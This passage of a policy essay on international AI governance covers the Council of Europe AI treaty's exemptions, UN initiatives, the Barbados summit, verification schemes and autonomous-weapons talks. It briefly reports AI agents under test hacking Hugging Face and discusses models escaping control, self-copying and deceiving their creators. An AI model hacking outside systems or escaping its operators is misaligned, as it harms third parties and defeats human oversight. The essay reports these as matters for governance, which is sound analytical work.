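If a ministry used the same tool to recruit civil servants, paragraph 1(a) would apply instead, and Ukraine would have the same duties as Norway. Even for private employers, the difference between the two countries may be small. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and either government can change its declaration at any time.

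The intelligence agency's software is outside the treaty. Under paragraph 2, a party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether a government agency or a contractor carries them out. The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human-rights law. That law limits intelligence agencies to some extent in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy. But the agency would not have to follow the treaty's own rules on risk assessment and complaints.

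The treaty does not define national security, and AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, warned that the term could extend to face recognition in public spaces. A government might then exempt a police face recognition system by describing it as a counter-terrorism measure. The explanatory report limits this somewhat, because a system that serves both security and other purposes remains covered for the other purposes.

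Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. A laboratory can ignore the treaty when it tests a model on old exam papers, but not when it tests the model on real job applicants, because that test could interfere with their rights. Once the laboratory releases the model, the model's design and development should in principle comply too. Amnesty International objects that the treaty does not explain how to judge whether a test could interfere with rights. The exemption would also make the treaty less useful as a minimum safety standard, since a frontier model could escape its operators' control before its release.

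Paragraph 4 excludes national defence completely and omits the reminder about human-rights law. The drafters took the wording from the Council's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the Council's work. The laws of war still apply to a military targeting system.

### Who wanted the exemptions

The United States led the push to let governments choose how to treat private companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, explains that the Biden administration could already give orders to federal agencies, but Congress had not agreed to regulate AI companies, so American negotiators would accept binding rules only for government AI. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a party opted out, and the talks stalled over this in January 2024. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024),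 a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom joined the United States in threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies.

Hoxtell sees the final text as an American success, with the EU winning only the requirement that each party declare its choice. That is mostly right, but Hoxtell goes too far in calling the private sector excluded. A party that chooses "other appropriate measures" still has a legal duty to address the risks companies create.

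The two sides swapped positions on national security, with European governments defending legal sovereignty against a binding human-rights rule. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted during the debate on the AI Act that security was a national matter, and they gave the European Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually gave way. Its worry about China joining was somewhat exaggerated, because a country that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

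### Objections and the case for a weaker text

In AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), more than 90 organisations and a number of academics asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, welcomed the treaty but regretted its unequal treatment of companies. Amnesty International wanted governments to show that each security exception was lawful, necessary and proportionate, but did not ask them to give up every exception. Human-rights law often uses this test, so negotiators had a workable alternative to a general exemption.

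Amnesty and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, also wanted the treaty to ban some uses of AI. Amnesty's list included face recognition in public, social scoring, predictive policing and emotion recognition. The EDPS (2024), which took part in the negotiations as part of the EU delegation, pointed out that the Council of Europe had banned a technology before, by adding a protocol against human cloning to its convention on biomedicine. It also warned that the treaty's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply it in different ways, and the declarations of Norway and Ukraine suggest that it was right.

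Defenders of the final text reply that a strict treaty with few members would protect fewer people. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text. They gave up little at home, since the AI Act would apply there anyway. They also had a precedent in the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which now has more than 70 parties, many of them outside Europe. A flexible treaty can also help a country with little experience of regulating AI. The Council and the Alan Turing Institute in London have developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, and any state can use it. In June 2025 the Council held a training course on it for about 100 participants from 30 countries.

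So far this bargain has produced signatures but few commitments. The United States, which did the most to loosen the rules on companies, signed in September 2024. Hoxtell thinks it is very unlikely to ratify under Trump, whose administration has since rejected global AI governance altogether. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also got the flexibility they wanted, and none had ratified by October 2026. Two years is not long for a treaty, and a stricter text might have attracted less support. But the concessions will be hard to reverse, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. Individual parties can still go further than the treaty requires, and those that want stricter common rules could agree on an additional protocol.

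### Signatures and ratification

The copy of the Treaty Database stored on October 23, 2026, listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country had signed in its own name. The EU ratified the treaty on May 15, 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the latest signatory a month later.

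The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. As of October, the treaty needed at least four more ratifications, followed by a waiting period of at least three months, so it could not enter into force before February 2027. Some websites wrongly state that it took effect in 2025.

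### The EU as an exporter of rules

The EU hopes that the treaty will spread its approach to AI. When the European Commission (2025) proposed ratification, it presented the treaty as a way to foster a common international approach. Hoxtell finds that the Commission had already brought ideas from the AI Act into the negotiations, such as matching obligations to the level of risk.

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU even without a treaty, which is how the Brussels effect arises. It can also apply if a system runs abroad and people in the EU use only its output. A company in Seoul that screens applicants for an employer in Frankfurt would therefore have to comply, even if it did all the work on servers in South Korea. Using AI in a way that the act bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025, Anthropic, Google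 and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps them show that they comply with the act, but Meta refused to sign.

Amnesty International points out that the act does not cover systems that European companies develop for export. A European company could therefore sell a foreign police force a system that the act would forbid at home. Amnesty wanted the Framework Convention to prohibit exports of technology incompatible with human rights, but the final text contains no such rule.

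In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and executives from companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral had asked for a two-year pause. The EU did not delay the act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, or its duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

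The delay weakens the claim that Europe sets the global standard. Foreign developers have less reason to redesign their products now, and governments considering copying the high-risk rules cannot yet see how well they work. But enforcing rules that companies had no practical way to follow would have made them less appealing to other countries, and the EU has not repealed them.

The deferral also affects the EU's promise to apply the Framework Convention to companies through the AI Act. The duties for hiring tools will not begin until December 2027, and tools already on the market by then will be exempt from most of them unless their design changes significantly. Until then, rejected applicants must rely mainly on older EU data protection and discrimination laws, which give some protection against fully automated decisions. The company in Seoul is already subject to South Korea's AI Basic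 Act, which took effect in January 2026 and covers hiring tools, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

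## The United Nations and the case for a binding safety floor

The Framework Convention exempts national defence and much research, and neither China nor India helped to write it. A safety floor for frontier AI would have to cover both countries, and probably also models that laboratories have not yet released. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, so proposals for a floor tend to be directed there. The number of leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly's annual high-level week rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

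### What the UN has built

Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts in October 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for capacity-building. It also considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but thought states might need one only if the risks grew more serious. UN members agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text adopted in September 2024.

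The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel summarises research on civilian AI and may not prescribe policy, but it warned in its preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

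A week after that report, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand, according to ITU. In these consultations, only governments ranked capacity-building first. But capacity-building overlaps with safety. In November the panel noted that AI models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a government needs people who can test models in local languages before it can enforce a safety rule. The meeting ended with a summary by its two chairs. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

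The UN General Assembly can recommend policies to states but cannot legislate for them. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto them. In practice, a binding safety floor would need a treaty, and the UN could do little more than host the negotiations.

### The Barbados summit

On November 23, 2026, a few weeks before the end of his term, Guterres co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with the government of Barbados. According to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he called on states to develop "within the next year" a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models.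 allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a milder call for states to "begin discussions" on the framework.

Neither version says the framework should be binding. The next day, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks. But he used "legally binding" only for a separate agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also told the summit that no single model for managing AI risk suits every country, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. His proposal is therefore compatible with a binding floor but does not require one, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

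Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted both national control and common rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) paraphrases her as saying that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She added that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country basic computing power. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, Mottley said it should, and that the switch should be a condition of the sale. A kill switch would protect Barbados from a model that its own ministries and banks use, but not from attackers abroad, so a small state might want common rules as well.

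### The argument for a floor

The argument starts from the premise that some AI harms cross borders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers in dozens of countries rely on to share models. Those developers' governments had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counts the hack among the events behind the alarm at the General Assembly in September.

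The next premise is that restraint puts developers and countries at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests gives its rivals three months to catch up, and a government that requires the tests puts its whole industry in that position. Guterres calls the result a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). AFP reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed. Any of the first three could slow down his own company without asking anyone, so their public appeals suggest that they fear losing ground if they slow down alone.

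If both premises hold, states need a common minimum, and it must be binding, because a state under competitive pressure can drop a voluntary pledge when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

The second premise is weaker than the first. The Brussels effect suggests that a large market can sometimes keep its standards without a treaty. The minimum also may not need to cover every state from the start. Since the United States and China hold most of the computing power for frontier AI, an agreement between the two would cover most of the danger for now. Supporters of a universal floor answer that this will change as chips get cheaper and methods spread, and that developers could move to whichever country had stayed out. That seems right in the long run, but it supports starting with two countries and adding the rest later.

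### Red lines and a draft treaty

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's high-level week. They asked governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' suggested examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

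By early December 2026 governments had made no such agreement. The nearest thing was an appeal by leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help states verify compliance and convene them when AI crosses a capability threshold. Kazakhstan, which had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO that summer, signed the appeal. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) reviewed the list in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The appeal has no legal force, prohibits nothing and falls well short of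 what the red lines campaign wanted.

Scientists have found agreement easier. Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted to rule out systems that help people design weapons of mass destruction, independently carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, the group called for an international body that would get states to adopt minimum safety measures, such as registering advanced models. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked for red lines that states could verify.

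These statements counter a common American argument that nobody in China takes seriously the risk of losing control of AI. Some of the Chinese signatories advise their government, but they do not make policy, and Beijing has never offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went further in November 2025 and published the text of a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would start with the United States and China. Parties would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023. They would also move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that the treaty's inspectors could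 monitor. This is much more than a safety floor, because it would stop states from building even carefully developed frontier models. The treaty is useful mainly because it shows how much monitoring a firm limit might require.

### What would make a state comply

An invented example shows how reliable verification would have to be. Suppose a state gains 10 units by secretly breaking a safety rule and loses 40 if others catch it. It complies when the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection times 40, is at least 10. The probability of detection must therefore be at least 25%.

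The result depends heavily on the numbers. If Security Council vetoes blocked the penalty in half of detected cases, detection would have to reach 50%. If the state expected to gain 60, perhaps because it thought the first superintelligent system would bring lasting military dominance, even certain detection would not deter it. But a state that breaks a safety rule also endangers its own people. If it expected to lose 4 from accidents at home, its net gain would fall from 10 to 6, and detection of 15% would be enough. A floor is therefore most likely to hold if governments believe the risks are real, and it would need much stronger enforcement if they mainly see AI development as a race.

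Critics doubt that inspectors could achieve even these rates, since a model is only a file that someone can copy in minutes. Supporters reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training and that the developer keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would then check the records from a random sample of chips against the log. A large secret run uses so many chips that even a small sample would probably include some of them. The method works less well for small runs, which matter more as developers learn to do more with less computing power, and it does not stop anyone from stealing a finished model. Verification might therefore work for rules about large training runs well before it works for rules about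 how people use AI.

Holdouts are a more serious problem, because the United States rejects global governance and China accepts only rules it has agreed to. Trade restrictions can put pressure on them. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. But the United States helped lead that treaty, whereas it would be a target of trade measures under an AI treaty it had refused to join. Trump has already threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules.

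Some opponents worry more about what would happen if a treaty worked, because a body that could inspect every large data centre and stop a training run would hold enormous power, and a few governments might gain control of it. It could also entrench the current balance of power between states, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Supporters point out that power over AI is already concentrated. At the Barbados summit Guterres described it as moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica. That is a good reason for some public control, but it does not justify a powerful inspectorate if a body with fewer powers would be enough.

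Rules can also come too early. A treaty that set its limit by computing power could be out of date before it entered into force. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial answer here too, because its parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without a new ratification. A similar rule would let an AI treaty keep up with the technology, but it could also bind a state to a limit it had voted against, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept for frontier AI.

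### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to combine a safety floor with national control. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states (or "jurisdictions") and leave companies to national regulators. States would agree on minimum standards, then each would write its own laws and license its own developers. The organization would audit whether those laws met the standards and whether the state enforced them. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries AI chips. A state could still decline to take part, but it would lose customers and suppliers.

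Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards. In 2021 it found that Mexico did not. Without taking over the Mexican regulator, it barred Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

The comparison with aviation makes the proposal look a little easier to enforce than it is. An aircraft has to land, whereas a customer can reach a foreign model over the internet, and customs officers would struggle to tell which goods had relied on one. The chip ban would also depend on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry.

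Other designs ask states to give up more, or achieve less:

| Design | Existing model | What a state gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel | Nothing | It cannot make rules |
| Certification of states | Civil aviation | Access to markets and chips if it falls below the minimum | Large markets must take part |
| International inspectorate | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Secrecy in its data centres | Leading states may refuse entry |
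| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Its own frontier projects | It concentrates power in one place |

The idea of using market access as leverage has lasted longer than the details of the 2023 plan. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 suggested using it to enforce global standards. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants each country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements, without waiting for a treaty. In a video message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter a market. The leaders' appeal of September 2026 emphasizes a new institution more than market access. Stanciuc reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global agreement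 during Britain's G20 presidency, though he had not signed the appeal.

### Autonomous weapons as a test case

For more than a decade, governments have discussed a possible red line on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most states want some legal limits on them. In the General Assembly, 152 states voted for a resolution on the subject in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) received 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions. The opponents included Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and the United States, which had voted in favour a year earlier. In 2026, the number in favour was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

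These large majorities supported rather weak texts. The 2025 resolution asked states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation". Campaigners found this extremely disappointing, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The United States opposed even a milder resolution that year on military AI in general. It objected that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, as Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

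The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. That procedure worked in 1995, when the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

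At the review conference in Geneva that November, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the last two days. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Løvold supports a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, but his account of the result matches AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which describes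 a softened agreement to extend the discussions for two more years.

The majority could now write a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, and more than 160 states joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and since late 2025 five countries that border Russia have left the treaty because they feel threatened. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still stigmatise the weapons and restrain its members, but it would not control the largest arsenals.

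A safety floor for frontier AI might fare somewhat better than limits on autonomous weapons. An army benefits from an autonomous weapon that works as intended, but an AI system that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. Even so, if each state in the negotiations had a veto, one government could still block the floor.

### What the public wants

The public in many countries seems more open to international rules than the US and Russian governments are. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. About 70% thought AI needed regulation. Asked what form regulation should take, 76% favoured international laws, slightly more than the share who favoured regulation by national governments. Respondents could support several forms at once,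 so the result does not show that they wanted international laws to replace national ones.

The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China, on whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own country and 53% the EU, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. People may therefore like the idea of international law and still object if the United States or China writes it. Neither survey asked respondents whether they would accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, or slower access to new models, in exchange for a binding rule.
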